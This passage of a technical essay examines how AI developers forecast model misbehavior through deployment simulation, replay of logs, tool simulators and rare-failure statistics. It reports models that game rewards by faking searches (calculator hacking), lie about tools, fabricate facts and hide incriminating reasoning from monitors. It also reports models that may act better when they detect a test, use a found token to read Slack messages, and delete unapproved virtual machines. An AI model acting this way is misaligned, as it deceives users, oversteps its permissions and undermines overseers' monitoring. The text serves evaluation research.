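| Revised forecasts of April 20 | 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| After the corrections | 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

Only the April forecasts had a better average score than the assumption of unchanged rates, and that advantage was not statistically significant. In the final analysis, the simulation was more accurate in slightly more than half the categories, but its average score was worse. Three categories largely determined the average scores. The rate at which the model lied about its tools rose from 65.0 to 206.8 per 100,000, close to the simulation's forecast of 198.2. For fabricated facts, the simulation predicted 127.2, but the measured rate was 322.3, much closer to the old rate of 267.7. These two results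 almost cancel in the average, and a bad forecast for a behavior called calculator hacking makes the simulation's average worse than that of the unchanged rates.

Williams and colleagues argue that the simulation is most useful where rates change a lot. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than an assumption of no change in 8, compared with 3 of the other 9. But grouping the categories by how much they changed favors this argument. Assuming no change is wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every category of the first group and by less than that in every category of the second, so almost any reasonable forecast would beat it more often in the first. The result for lying about tools is a better argument for the simulation. A developer who assumes the old rate will continue can never foresee an increase, whereas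 the simulation would have let them foresee a threefold one.

The comparison with hard prompts favors the simulation more, but the result is less secure than *p* = 0.047 suggests. The researchers decline to call it confirmatory because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. Nearly all of the simulation's advantage comes from three categories in which the baseline's forecast was far too low. For example, GPT-5.4 failed none of the hard prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line forecast a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The measured rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

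### Calculator hacking and the search for new misbehavior

A forecast can only cover categories of misbehavior that someone has already defined, and a new model may misbehave in other ways. The study's one example is calculator hacking, in which GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had performed a search. A user who asks for 17 percent of 2,340 might get the right number but a false impression of where it came from. The researchers classify this as reward hacking, in which a model learns a shortcut that earns reward in training without doing what its developers wanted.

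According to Williams and colleagues, their automated audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 deployment would have found calculator hacking before release. Old conversations can reveal a failure that the recorded model never had, because the candidate model produces it in its own response. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found calculator hacking at a similar rate when GPT-5.1 continued public conversations recorded in 2023 and 2024.

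This is weak evidence of the audit's sensitivity (the share of new misbehaviors it would find). The researchers had only one case, and they already knew of the behavior when they ran the audit. An audit that finds a quarter of new misbehaviors would pass a single test of this kind one time in four. Calculator hacking was also easy to come across, since OpenAI reports that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behavior in the study. Williams and colleagues call the evidence limited for much the same reasons.

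There is also no complete list of the new misbehaviors to check the audit against. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind, as the researchers had predicted. Their statistical argument depends on the audit detecting every kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample. If the audit cannot detect some subtle form of deception, it will miss that form in both the simulation and the real conversations, and the list of categories will look complete even though it isn't.

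Forecasts of a behavior can still be inaccurate after it has been discovered. For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Using the old rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 3. The researchers attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports no calculator hacking in a simulated deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had changed the simulation considerably by then, but given the size of the earlier underestimate, finding no cases in simulation is weak evidence that there will be none in deployment.

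### When the grader is wrong

All these "measured" rates are counts of what a grader flagged. Let *r* be the true misbehavior rate, *a* the grader's recall (the share of real failures that it flags), and *b* its false-positive rate (the share of acceptable responses that it flags). The grader then reports a rate of

*g* = *a* · *r* + *b* · (1 − *r*).

When failures are rare, even a grader with a low false-positive rate can produce more false flags than true ones. If 10 responses in 100,000 are real failures, a grader with 90 percent recall and a 0.02 percent false-positive rate would flag 9 of the failures and about 20 of the 99,990 acceptable responses, so about 20 of its 29 flags would be false.

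Now suppose the simulation reproduces deployment perfectly. The same grader flags 29 per 100,000 in both the simulation and the real conversations. The multiplicative error is 1, a perfect score, but both figures are almost three times the true rate. If a deception is too subtle for the grader to detect, the forecast and the measured rate are both zero even though the failures continue. Checking forecasts after release shows whether the simulation predicts the grader's labels, but only people or independent evidence can show whether those labels are right.

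False positives also make changes in the true rate look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 10 to 20, the number of flags rises from 29 to 38, an increase of only 31 percent, which the study's threshold of 1.5 would class as a small change. A constant number of false flags makes each deployment look more like the last, which favors the baseline that assumes unchanged rates. Some of that baseline's good performance could therefore be due to grader errors, though the published results do not show how much.

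OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) contains real examples of such errors. GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on hard prompts about hate, but the cause was requests to translate hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. The card also reports an apparent rise in fabricated facts and a suspicion that the software that removes personal details from conversations causes false positives, possibly at different rates for the two models. Different error rates are worse than a constant error because they can produce an apparent change where there is none.

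Reviewers can measure false positives with fairly little effort by reading the flagged responses. In the example above, they would read 29 and find that 9 are real. Missed failures are much harder to find, because only one remains among nearly 100,000 unflagged responses. Developers therefore usually estimate recall on failures they already know about, which leaves out any that nobody has found. For a monitor of its internal coding agents, OpenAI used 21 real transcripts that people had labeled as serious misbehavior, and the monitor recognized them in 97.6 percent of attempts. On 63 borderline transcripts, it gave the serious rating only 69 percent of the time.

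Recall may also differ between models. The graders for misalignment infer a model's intent from its written reasoning, and some models reveal less there. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53 percent fewer flags for higher-severity misbehavior than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. If recall fell from 90 to 45 percent between two models, the number of correct flags would halve without any change in behavior, so the count of flags alone cannot separate better behavior from less revealing reasoning. Better behavior probably explains at least part of Astra's drop, since Astra also did better in tests of its actions. In one, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked off-limits parts of the test system in 55.4 percent of attempts at very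 hard hacking problems, and Astra never did.

A developer who finds that a grader is poor will want to replace it, but also needs to keep it frozen. OpenAI published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. By July, it had changed its simulation pipeline so much that, according to the GPT-5.6 card, it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened. The card instead reports how well the new pipeline reproduces GPT-5.5's rates from GPT-5.5's own conversations, with a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. This tests the simulation of a model already in use, which is easier than forecasting the next one. A developer could avoid the conflict by keeping the old measurement procedure and running it once on the new model's real conversations, alongside the improved version.

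## Replay and the influence of the recorded system

A forecast made by replay can be wrong even with a perfect grader, because replay assumes that the recorded inputs would have been the same if another system had been running. Replaying a job log assumes that users would have submitted the same jobs at the same times to a different scheduler, and replaying a chat log assumes that they would have written the same messages to a different model. The chat assumption is most plausible for the opening message and less plausible for each later one.

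### Open and closed systems

How badly the assumption fails depends on what prompts users to send their next request. *Open Versus Closed* (Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter, 2006) distinguishes open systems, where requests arrive regardless of how quickly the system answers earlier ones, from closed systems, where a fixed number of users each submit a request, wait for the answer, think for a while and submit the next. A slow answer therefore delays later requests only in a closed system. A simulation that submits every job at its recorded time treats the supercomputer as open, although users often wait for one result before deciding what to run next.

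The choice between an open and a closed model can change the conclusion of a test. Schroeder and colleagues tried both on a web server, the database of an online bookstore and an auction site, with the same load and request sizes. At high load, average response times could be more than ten times as long in the open model as in the closed one. Serving short requests first helped a great deal in the open model and much less in the closed one.

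A short calculation shows why the order matters so little in a closed system. Suppose *N* users each submit a new request the moment they receive an answer. The system then always contains *N* requests. If it completes *X* requests per second, Little's law, a basic result of queueing theory, gives an average response time of

*T* = *N* / *X*.

With 50 users and 10 completions per second, *T* is five seconds. As long as the server never stands idle, reordering the requests does not change *X* in the long run, so it cannot change *T* either. In an open system the number of waiting requests can vary, and serving the short ones first keeps it down. (Backfilling can help even in a closed system, because it puts idle processors to work and so raises *X*.)

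Real services usually lie between open and closed. In a partly-open system, new users keep arriving, and after each answer a user makes another request with probability *p* or leaves. A visit contains 1/(1 − *p*) requests on average. As a rule of thumb, Schroeder and colleagues treat a service as open if an average visit has at most five requests and as closed if it has at least ten. In the ten web traces they examined, the average ranged from 1.2 to 12.9. Two sites covering competitions differed widely, with 2.4 for a chess match and 11.6 for a soccer World Cup, so the type of site is a poor guide to whether a service is open or closed.

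Those thresholds come from response times and may not hold for other measures, but the distinction between open and closed systems is still useful for AI. A chat in which the user asks one question and leaves is close to an open system. An agent's session, in which each of several hundred tool calls depends on the result of the last, is close to a closed one, and replay is much harder to justify for such a session.

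### The signature of the scheduler

Feitelson argues that no recorded workload is right for general use, because every log contains a signature of the system that produced it. He and his student Edi Shmueli demonstrated this with two simulated supercomputer sites. One site ran jobs strictly in order of arrival, and the other used the EASY backfilling scheduler. The simulated users waited for their jobs and reacted to delays, so each site generated its own workload, which the researchers saved as a log. They then replayed each log on the other site's scheduler, without users who could react.

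The strict-order scheduler became overloaded when it ran the log from the EASY site. EASY showed no significant advantage on the log from the strict-order site, because that log contained too little work to strain it.

In an invented example, the strict-order scheduler can complete at most 65 jobs an hour and EASY can complete 85. Users slow down when they have to wait, so they settle at submitting 60 jobs an hour under strict order and 80 under EASY. If an experimenter replays the EASY log under strict order, 80 jobs arrive every hour and 65 finish. The queue grows by 15 jobs an hour and reaches 360 after a day, whereas real users would have slowed down long before then. If the experimenter replays the strict-order log under EASY, 60 jobs arrive every hour and 60 finish. The result would not show that the same users could get a third more work done under EASY.

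Plain replay can never reveal a gain in throughput, because the log fixes the number of jobs. Feitelson's group ran a hundred simulations of each scheduler. The two had the same throughput when the simulations left out feedback from the system to the users, and EASY had the higher throughput when they included it. Shmueli and Feitelson argue in *On Simulation and Design of Parallel-Systems Schedulers* that the usual simulations have led to worse schedulers and even to the rejection of good designs. One design at risk favors short jobs that users have just submitted. People who get a quick result tend to submit another job soon, while those who wait a long time tend to take a break, so users submit more jobs per session under this scheduler. Plain replay leaves out those extra jobs, and the scheduler may look worse because the average response time rises.

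The remedy is to keep the order of each user's jobs and let the times change. If a user submitted job B after seeing the result of job A, the simulator holds B back until A has finished and the user has had time to think. Feitelson considers preserving this logic more important than repeating the recorded times exactly. Accounting logs do not record these dependencies, so the experimenter has to infer them from the pattern of submissions. The method corrects only the jobs' arrival times. Job B keeps the size and run time recorded in the log, even if a different result from A would have led the user to run something else.

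### A causal account from video streaming

In other cases, the recorded values themselves are wrong for the new system. *CausalSim* (Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues, 2022) studies the algorithms that choose the picture quality of streamed video. A player downloads video in chunks of a few seconds each, and higher-quality chunks are larger files. Researchers commonly test a new algorithm by replaying the download speeds from old sessions, but those speeds depend partly on chunk size. An internet connection takes time to speed up to the available capacity, so an algorithm that requests small chunks tends to produce lower recorded speeds on the same network.

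Suppose an old video streaming algorithm requested small chunks and recorded a speed of 2 megabits per second, on a connection that would have delivered larger chunks at 4 megabits per second. A new algorithm requests a 12-megabit chunk when the viewer has four seconds of video in reserve. In a replay at the recorded speed, the download takes six seconds and the video freezes for two. On the real connection, the download would have taken three seconds and the video would not have frozen.

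The paper expresses this with one equation. Let *a* be the algorithm's action (the chunk size), *u* the underlying state of the network, which nobody observes, and *m* the recorded value (the speed). Then

*m* = *F*(*a*, *u*).

Replay treats *m* as if it did not depend on *a*, which Alomar and colleagues call the exogenous trace assumption. Their simulator, CausalSim, assumes only that *u* does not depend on *a*, meaning that a player's choices do not alter the network's capacity. It estimates *u* from the recorded action and speed, then calculates the speed the new action would have produced under the same conditions.

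Many combinations of *F* and *u* could explain the same recordings, so the method needs data from a randomized trial. Puffer, a streaming service for research, assigns an algorithm to each session at random. Network conditions should therefore have the same distribution for every algorithm, although the distribution of recorded speeds differs between algorithms. CausalSim trains one neural network to estimate the conditions and another to predict, from those estimates, which algorithm was running. If the predictions are better than chance, the estimates are still influenced by the recorded algorithm, and training adjusts them until the predictions are no better than chance.

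The researchers tested this on more than 230,000 Puffer sessions by hiding one algorithm's data and predicting its results from recordings of the others. Conventional replay's predictions of the share of time viewers spent waiting were off by 49 to 68 percent, while CausalSim's were off by 2 to 28 percent. In one comparison, the amounts of buffered video that replay predicted resembled those of the recorded algorithm more than those of the simulated one.

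They then used CausalSim to tune an algorithm called BOLA1 and deployed the result on Puffer. Conventional replay had predicted that it would stall 1.34 times as much as a rival called BBA. With real viewers it stalled about 0.7 times as much, so replay ranked the two in the wrong order. Every simulator did well when the old and new algorithms made similar choices, but conventional replay got much worse as their choices diverged.

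In an agent's session, *a* is what the model does, *m* is the next user message or tool result, and *u* is whatever else determines *m*, including what the user wants and what is in the files. A developer could randomly assign users to models, as Puffer does with algorithms. But a user's intentions are much harder to estimate from a conversation than download speed, which is a single number. The model may also change what the user wants, which would violate even the weaker assumption that *a* does not affect *u*.

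### When an agent leaves the record

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to clean up a project folder. The old model lists 40 files and asks whether to delete them, and the user says no. The candidate model would have deleted them without asking. The trace contains the user's refusal only because the old model asked. If the prefix ends with that refusal, the candidate reads it, keeps the files, and passes.

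A prefix that ends with the original request lets the candidate delete the files, so an evaluator who samples from all user messages can still catch the failure. But the recording is of little use after the deletion. It has no message from a user who has just lost 40 files, so the evaluator cannot see whether the candidate would admit what it did. The recorded tool results are also wrong, because they still list the files.

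Long trajectories rarely stay on the record to the end. If the candidate takes the same action as the old model with probability *q* at each step, the chance that it is still on the record after *n* steps is *q*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 95 percent agreement, about half of all trajectories have diverged by step 14, about 8 percent remain on the record after 50 steps, and about one in 28,500 remains after 200 steps, which is not an unusual length for a coding agent. Even with 99 percent agreement, only 13 percent remain after 200 steps.

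This calculation is too pessimistic in one way, because many differences are harmless. An agent that reads two files in the opposite order departs from the recorded sequence, but the record still contains both results. Disagreements also tend to cluster in difficult tasks, so more of the trajectories from easy tasks still match. But keeping only the matching trajectories would create a worse problem than a small sample. The candidate did what the old model did in those trajectories, so they cannot contain any new misbehavior.

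### Prefixes, environments and the largest errors

Deployment simulation keeps the candidate close to the record by generating only one new turn per conversation. Two sources of error remain. The prefixes come from conversations with an older model, and the environment in which the candidate answers, including its tools and settings, may differ from the real one. Williams and colleagues separated the two for GPT-5.4 with an additional simulation, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own deployment. With *r*(5.4 → 5.2) as the forecast and *r*(5.4) as the real rate, the forecast error splits into two ratios:

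*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4 → 5.2) / *r*(5.4 → 5.4)] × [*r*(5.4 → 5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

In the first bracket, only the prefixes change, while the model and the simulated environment stay fixed, so this ratio measures prefix mismatch. The second bracket compares simulation with reality on GPT-5.4's own conversations, so it measures how faithful the simulated environment is. If the old prefixes halve a rate and the simulated environment doubles it, the two errors cancel.

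The researchers were somewhat surprised that the environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The worst forecast underestimated calculator hacking 21-fold. If old prefixes contributed at most a factor of 2.5 to that error, the environment must have contributed a factor of at least eight.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and they have since corrected this. Calculator hacking is a misuse of the browser tool, so a difference in how the model accessed that tool could plausibly have suppressed it. Engineers can fix errors of this kind without predicting what users would have said.

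The prefix error was small for two closely related models, but the streaming results suggest that it would grow for a candidate that behaves very differently from its predecessor. The first ratio also combines two effects, because conversations with GPT-5.4 differ from those with GPT-5.2 both in what the model had written and in what users were asking about at the time.

OpenAI now limits the environment error by comparing one simulation with another. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it had both the new model and GPT-5.5 continue the same GPT-5.5 conversations. If the simulated environment halves a rate for both models, the ratio between them is still correct. Using this method, OpenAI predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40 percent, from 0.05 to 0.07 percent of turns. The correction fails if the environment affects the models differently, for example if only one tends to use a tool that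 is simulated incorrectly. The comparison is also slightly uneven because GPT-5.5 continues its own words, while GPT-5.6 Sol continues another model's.

### Why only one turn

To simulate a second turn, the evaluator needs a user reply to the candidate's first response. That reply would usually come from another language model simulating the user, which would introduce errors of its own.

The split of the forecast error may explain why extra turns did not improve the estimates of Williams and colleagues. In GPT-5.4's own conversations, real users had reacted to the model's earlier replies. The prefix ratio therefore already includes the effect of a shared history between the user and the new model, and it never exceeded about 2.5. A simulated user could at best remove that part of the error, and could easily add as much error as it removed.

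History probably matters more for some behaviors than for others. In one of the study's categories, emotional reliance, the model encourages a user to depend on it in a harmful way, which seems likely to develop over many exchanges. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 10.6 cases per 100,000 turns, but the measured rate was 32.1. With a limit of 2.5 on the prefix error, history could explain most of that threefold difference, though the environment could also be responsible.

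A coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Stopping the replay at the end of the turn avoids having to simulate the user, but the candidate's tool calls can still diverge from the recorded ones as early as the second or third call. The evaluation then needs another source for any tool results missing from the recording.

### Simulating the tools

An evaluator could let the candidate model use the real tools, but the model might then leak data or damage live systems, which is the kind of harm the test is meant to predict. Restoring every outside system to its state at the time of the recording is usually impractical. Williams and colleagues instead use a tool simulator, a second language model that writes the result of each tool call. On its own, the simulator would have to guess the contents of files it had never been shown, so the researchers gave it four aids.

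With the original trajectory, a simulator can return the recorded result when the candidate model repeats a recorded call, and adapt that result when the call is similar. It can also reproduce failures from the original session, such as a service that was briefly unavailable. The trajectory becomes less useful as the candidate's actions diverge from the old model's.

The second aid is a copy of the code as it stood at the time, including files the user had not yet committed to version control. The simulator can run the candidate's commands on this copy in a container, an isolated environment, and report the actual results. For anything outside the code, it can search a database of tool calls and results from other conversations to see what a tool's output normally looks like. It can also query read-only versions of network services to see what a request would probably have returned.

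Suppose the candidate fixes a bug, runs the tests, checks the status of a build server and posts a message to a colleague. The simulator can run the tests in the container and look up the build server's status. It writes a plausible confirmation for the message, based on past examples, and sends nothing to the colleague. If the candidate then reads the channel, the simulator has to add the message to the result, because the real channel does not contain it. The build server may also be a problem, because its status could have changed since the recording.

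### What the realism test measures

Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees who used Codex, the company's coding agent. For each trajectory, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw the shared prefix and two versions of the final turn, in random order, and had to pick the real one. GPT-5.4 had produced the real turn with real tools, while GPT-5.5 had produced the other with simulated tools.

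Without the four aids, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6 percent of the time, so it was right almost nine times out of ten. With all four, it chose the simulated version 49.5 percent of the time. Each aid the researchers tested separately also helped. The improvement shows that the aids removed the signs of simulation that this judge had relied on.

A result close to 50 percent does not show that the two versions are indistinguishable, because another judge might notice a difference that this one missed. The simulator was also GPT-5.4, and a model may overlook its own kinds of mistakes. The researchers had improved the simulator's and judge's prompts in turn over eight rounds, which strengthened the judge but also fitted the simulator to that particular judge.

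The average can also hide differences. Suppose half the tasks involve a database, and the judge picks the simulated version in all of those and the real version in all the others. The score would be 50 percent, but anyone who noticed the pattern could tell the versions apart every time. The two versions also came from different models, so the judge may have responded partly to GPT-5.5's style rather than to the quality of the tool results.

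AVplausible tool result can still make a safety forecast wrong. Suppose a real command would have failed with a permission error, but the simulator reports success. The transcript looks ordinary, but the candidate model never encounters the error that might have led it to look for someone else's password. If such obstacles arise in one task out of a thousand, the simulator could get all of them wrong with almost no effect on its realism score.

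Comparing misbehavior rates is a more direct test. When GPT-5.4 continued its own internal trajectories with simulated tools, Williams and colleagues found rates in each category similar to those in the real traffic. OpenAI's simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol provides some evidence that the method can also predict changes between models. The simulation predicted that the model would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. This was easier than forecasting the behavior of an entirely new model, because some of the prefixes came from sessions with a pre-final version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

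### The GPT-6 Astra simulation

OpenAI repeated the exercise for GPT-6 Astra. It selected 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks, each with at least one tool call and a conversation and workspace that it could restore. GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra each produced a new final turn for every task, using the real Codex software and simulated tools. A monitor then rated the severity of each turn from 0 to 4. Level 3 means behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 means the behavior is part of a broader misaligned plan.

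| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Flags at severity 3 | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Flags at severity 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tasks flagged at severity 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The difference in severe flags is unlikely to be due to chance. If the flags are independent, counts of 34 and 73 are compatible with a true reduction of about 30 to 70 percent. However, Astra received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials. In one of Astra's severe cases, a user had asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. OpenAI reports that Astra found a service's secret token in the settings of a running program and used it to read Slack messages as that service, without asking for permission.

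In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.6 Sol mistook the simulated version for the real one 42.6 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the earlier simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates are lower than the 49.5 percent in the original study, but that study used an older model as the judge, so the simulator may not have become any worse.

Both models worked on the same tasks with the same kind of simulated tools, so many of the simulator's errors should affect them equally. This makes the comparison more reliable than either rate on its own. The comparison would still be misleading if Astra recognized the simulation more often and behaved better as a result.

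Requiring a workspace that OpenAI could restore may also have excluded some of the most dangerous sessions. In one incident during internal use, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and force-removed working copies of code. OpenAI says the model later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost. A copy of the user's code would not have included those machines, so in a replay the simulator would have had to generate their contents and the result of the removal command.

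## Sampling and rare failures

Even with perfect tool simulation, a replay will miss an incident like the one with the virtual machines if the sample contains no similar session. The simplest method is uniform sampling, which gives every recorded turn the same chance of selection. Its accuracy in estimating a failure rate depends mainly on how many failures the sample contains. If an evaluator finds *K* failures, that count typically varies by about √*K* due to chance, so the estimated rate has a relative error of about 1/√*K*, which is 10 percent with 100 failures and 50 percent with four. When a model fails once in 100,000 runs, collecting 100 failures takes about 10 million runs, which *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls computationally infeasible.

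### What a clean sample shows

Often the evaluator finds no failures at all. Suppose that *N* turns are independent and that each fails with probability *p*. The chance of a clean sample is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. The usual 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean sample would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

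*p* ≈ 3/*N*.

By the rule of three, if a model never fails in n independent runs, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares two secret values without leaking information through its running time. Neither the original nor the fine-tuned model typically fails in 2,000 runs. Either could still fail up to 150 times per 100,000 runs, so a test of that size cannot show whether the fine-tuning helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to establish that it did.

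Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations would contain 0.1 such failures on average, and the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − *e*<sup>−0.1</sup>, or about 10 percent. If the simulation contains no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is three per million, which is 30 times the true rate. An evaluator would need 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of seeing the failure at least once. A service that handles a billion conversations would have about 100 such failures.

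### OpenAI's detection threshold

The rule of three assumes that the evaluator would recognize a single failure, which is optimistic for a kind of misbehavior nobody has described yet. Williams and colleagues relied on their audit only for kinds that appeared at least ten times, so they calculated how common a new kind had to be for at least ten appearances to be nearly certain.

The sample from GPT-5.4's deployment contained about 700,000 conversations. The researchers accepted a 5 percent risk of missing anything above the threshold and allowed for up to ten new kinds, which leaves a risk of 0.5 percent for each. If a kind appears λ times on average in samples of this size, the chance of fewer than ten appearances is very nearly

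Σ *e*<sup>−λ</sup> λ<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!,

summed over *k* from 0 to 9. This equals 0.005 when λ is 20, and 20 in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000. The rule of three would have given 0.43 per 100,000 for the same sample. Most of the difference comes from requiring ten sightings instead of one.

Misbehavior just below the threshold could still occur up to 28,600 times in a billion turns. The chance of missing a kind of misbehavior rises quickly as it gets rarer. At half the threshold rate, it would appear ten times on average and have a 46 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the audit reliably noticed a new kind only after 100 appearances, the threshold would be about 18 per 100,000 turns.

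### Sessions are not independent

These calculations treat each turn as a separate piece of evidence. Turns from one session often aren't separate, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions will probably act on the same misunderstanding several times. Let ρ be the correlation between failures in two turns of the same session. It is 0 if the turns are unrelated and 1 if a session's turns either all fail or all succeed. In a session of *b* turns, the variance of the number of failures has *b* terms from the single turns and *b*(*b* − 1) terms, each smaller by the factor ρ, from pairs of turns. Dividing the total by *b*, its value for independent turns, gives the design effect:

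*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)ρ.

Suppose an evaluator replays 20,000 sessions of 50 turns each, a million turns in all, and the correlation ρ between turns in the same session is 0.1. The design effect is 5.9, so the million turns give as much information as about 169,000 independent ones. If no turn fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 1.8 per 100,000 turns, rather than the 0.3 it would be if all the turns were independent.

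Williams and colleagues avoid most of this problem by drawing single turns at random from a very large log, because two turns rarely come from the same session. Repeating one turn many times makes the problem worse. In a September 2026 assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems, Anthropic notes that extra samples from the same point in a transcript add little precision because they are highly correlated.

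A single user can also dominate a log. Feitelson reports that one user submitted 57 percent of the jobs in the log of HPC2N, a Swedish computing cluster, and 257 others submitted the rest. Anyone who tests schedulers on this log risks tuning them to one person's habits. The "user" may also be an entry point for jobs from an outside system, in which case the log doesn't show who the real users were. If user *i* submitted a share *s<sub>i</sub>* of the jobs, and each user's jobs are all alike, the log is only as informative as one with 1/Σ*s<sub>i</sub>*² equally active users. The largest user alone limits this number to 1/0.57², or about three, even though the log has 258 users.

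A much smaller burst of jobs can also distort results. A log from the Cornell Theory Center (CTC) covers 79,302 jobs over 11 months. One user submitted 2,080 of them, or 2.6 percent, nearly all on a single day. When researchers replayed the log and raised the load in 1 percent steps, the average slowdown jumped up and down from one step to the next. Without that user's burst, the results formed a smooth curve.

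### Removing bursts

Feitelson calls such bursts flurries and argues for removing them from a log before using it. They differ from the normal workload and from one another, so handling one well may not help a scheduler with the next. Critics object that editing the data makes the results less scientifically valid. Feitelson replies that using data as is reflects ignorance, and that removing data is acceptable if researchers say exactly what they removed and why. The Parallel Workloads Archive offers cleaned versions of many logs alongside the originals and documents the filters.

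Feitelson's argument is persuasive for schedulers, but for a safety study the burst may be the incident that matters. It could be an agent stuck in a loop, trying a forbidden command 2,000 times, or an attacker testing 2,000 versions of a prompt. A filter that removes sudden surges from single accounts would delete both. The `pwd` entries in the NASA log are safe to remove because someone found out what they were. An evaluator can decide whether to remove a burst only after learning what caused it, since its size and strangeness don't show whether it was harmless. Feitelson also reports that many logs contain flurries up to a few times a year, so it is normal for a log to have some, even though each one is unusual.

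Suppose a month's trace of 100,000 sessions contains 30 failures, 26 of them from one customer on one afternoon. The failure rate is 30 per 100,000 with the burst and 4 without it. Neither figure is a good forecast for next month, which may have no bursts or two of them. It is more useful to report a background rate of 4 per 100,000 and, separately, one burst of 26 failures. How often bursts occur remains very uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval from one burst in a month runs from about one every three years to five or six a month.

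Feitelson's resampling method can show how much a result depends on one user. The experimenter splits the log into one job stream per user, then draws users at random to build many new workloads. An evaluator could do the same with customers. The customer with the burst would be missing from some of the new traces and appear twice in others, and the measured rate would vary between about 4 and 56 per 100,000, which a single average would not show.

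### Sampling risky traffic more heavily

An evaluator who knows where failures are likely can look there more often. In stratified sampling, the evaluator divides the traffic into groups, samples each group separately, and weights the results by each group's share of the traffic. If group *h* makes up a share *W<sub>h</sub>* of all turns, and *K<sub>h</sub>* of its *n<sub>h</sub>* sampled turns fail, the estimated overall rate is

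*r* = Σ *W<sub>h</sub>* · *K<sub>h</sub>* / *n<sub>h</sub>*.

Suppose a classifier marks 1 percent of turns as risky, such as requests to delete or overwrite files. The model fails on 1 in 1,000 risky turns and 1 in a million others. The overall failure rate is about 1.1 per 100,000 turns, and the risky turns contribute 1.0 of that. A uniform sample of 100,000 turns would contain about one failure on average, with a one in three chance of containing none.

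If the evaluator instead takes 50,000 turns from each group, the risky half should contain about 50 failures and the quiet half will probably contain none. The weighted estimate would then be 1.0 per 100,000, which is close to the true rate and much more stable than the estimate from a uniform sample.

The upper bound is far less reassuring, at 7.2 per 100,000, more than six times the true rate. It is the sum of the bounds for the two groups. Fifty failures in 50,000 risky turns limit that group's contribution to about 1.3 per 100,000. Finding no failures in 50,000 quiet turns leaves a bound of 6 per 100,000 for the quiet group, or 5.9 after weighting. Over four fifths of the total is therefore uncertainty about traffic that rarely fails. A uniform sample with one failure would have given a smaller upper bound, 4.7 per 100,000, because it contains nearly twice as many quiet turns.

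Oversampling the risky group can therefore go too far. The estimate has the smallest variance when each group's sample size is proportional to *W<sub>h</sub>*√*p<sub>h</sub>*, where *p<sub>h</sub>* is the group's failure rate. In this example, about three quarters of the sample should come from the quiet group. With the half-and-half sample, a failure from the quiet group counts 99 times as much as one from the risky group. About one such sample in 20 contains a failure from the quiet group, and its estimate is about three times too high. If the classifier overlooks some kind of dangerous request, those requests end up in the quiet group, where the evaluator is least likely to find them. If they cause the most severe failures, the error in expected harm is larger still.

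Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling as a future extension of deployment simulation. Anthropic has used this approach on its training data to estimate how often a model did something reckless, dishonest or risky and excused it on the grounds that the environment was simulated. It sampled training episodes from families of simulated computer and website tasks, graded them, and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. For Claude Mythos 5, the estimated rate on these tasks fell from 0.65 percent early in training to 0.14 percent late.

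### Estimating very small probabilities

Importance sampling applies the same weighting to individual inputs or outputs. The evaluator draws *k* examples from an artificial distribution *Q*, in which failures are common, and corrects for how likely each example is under the real distribution *P*:

*r* = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) · *P*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) / *Q*(*x<sub>i</sub>*),

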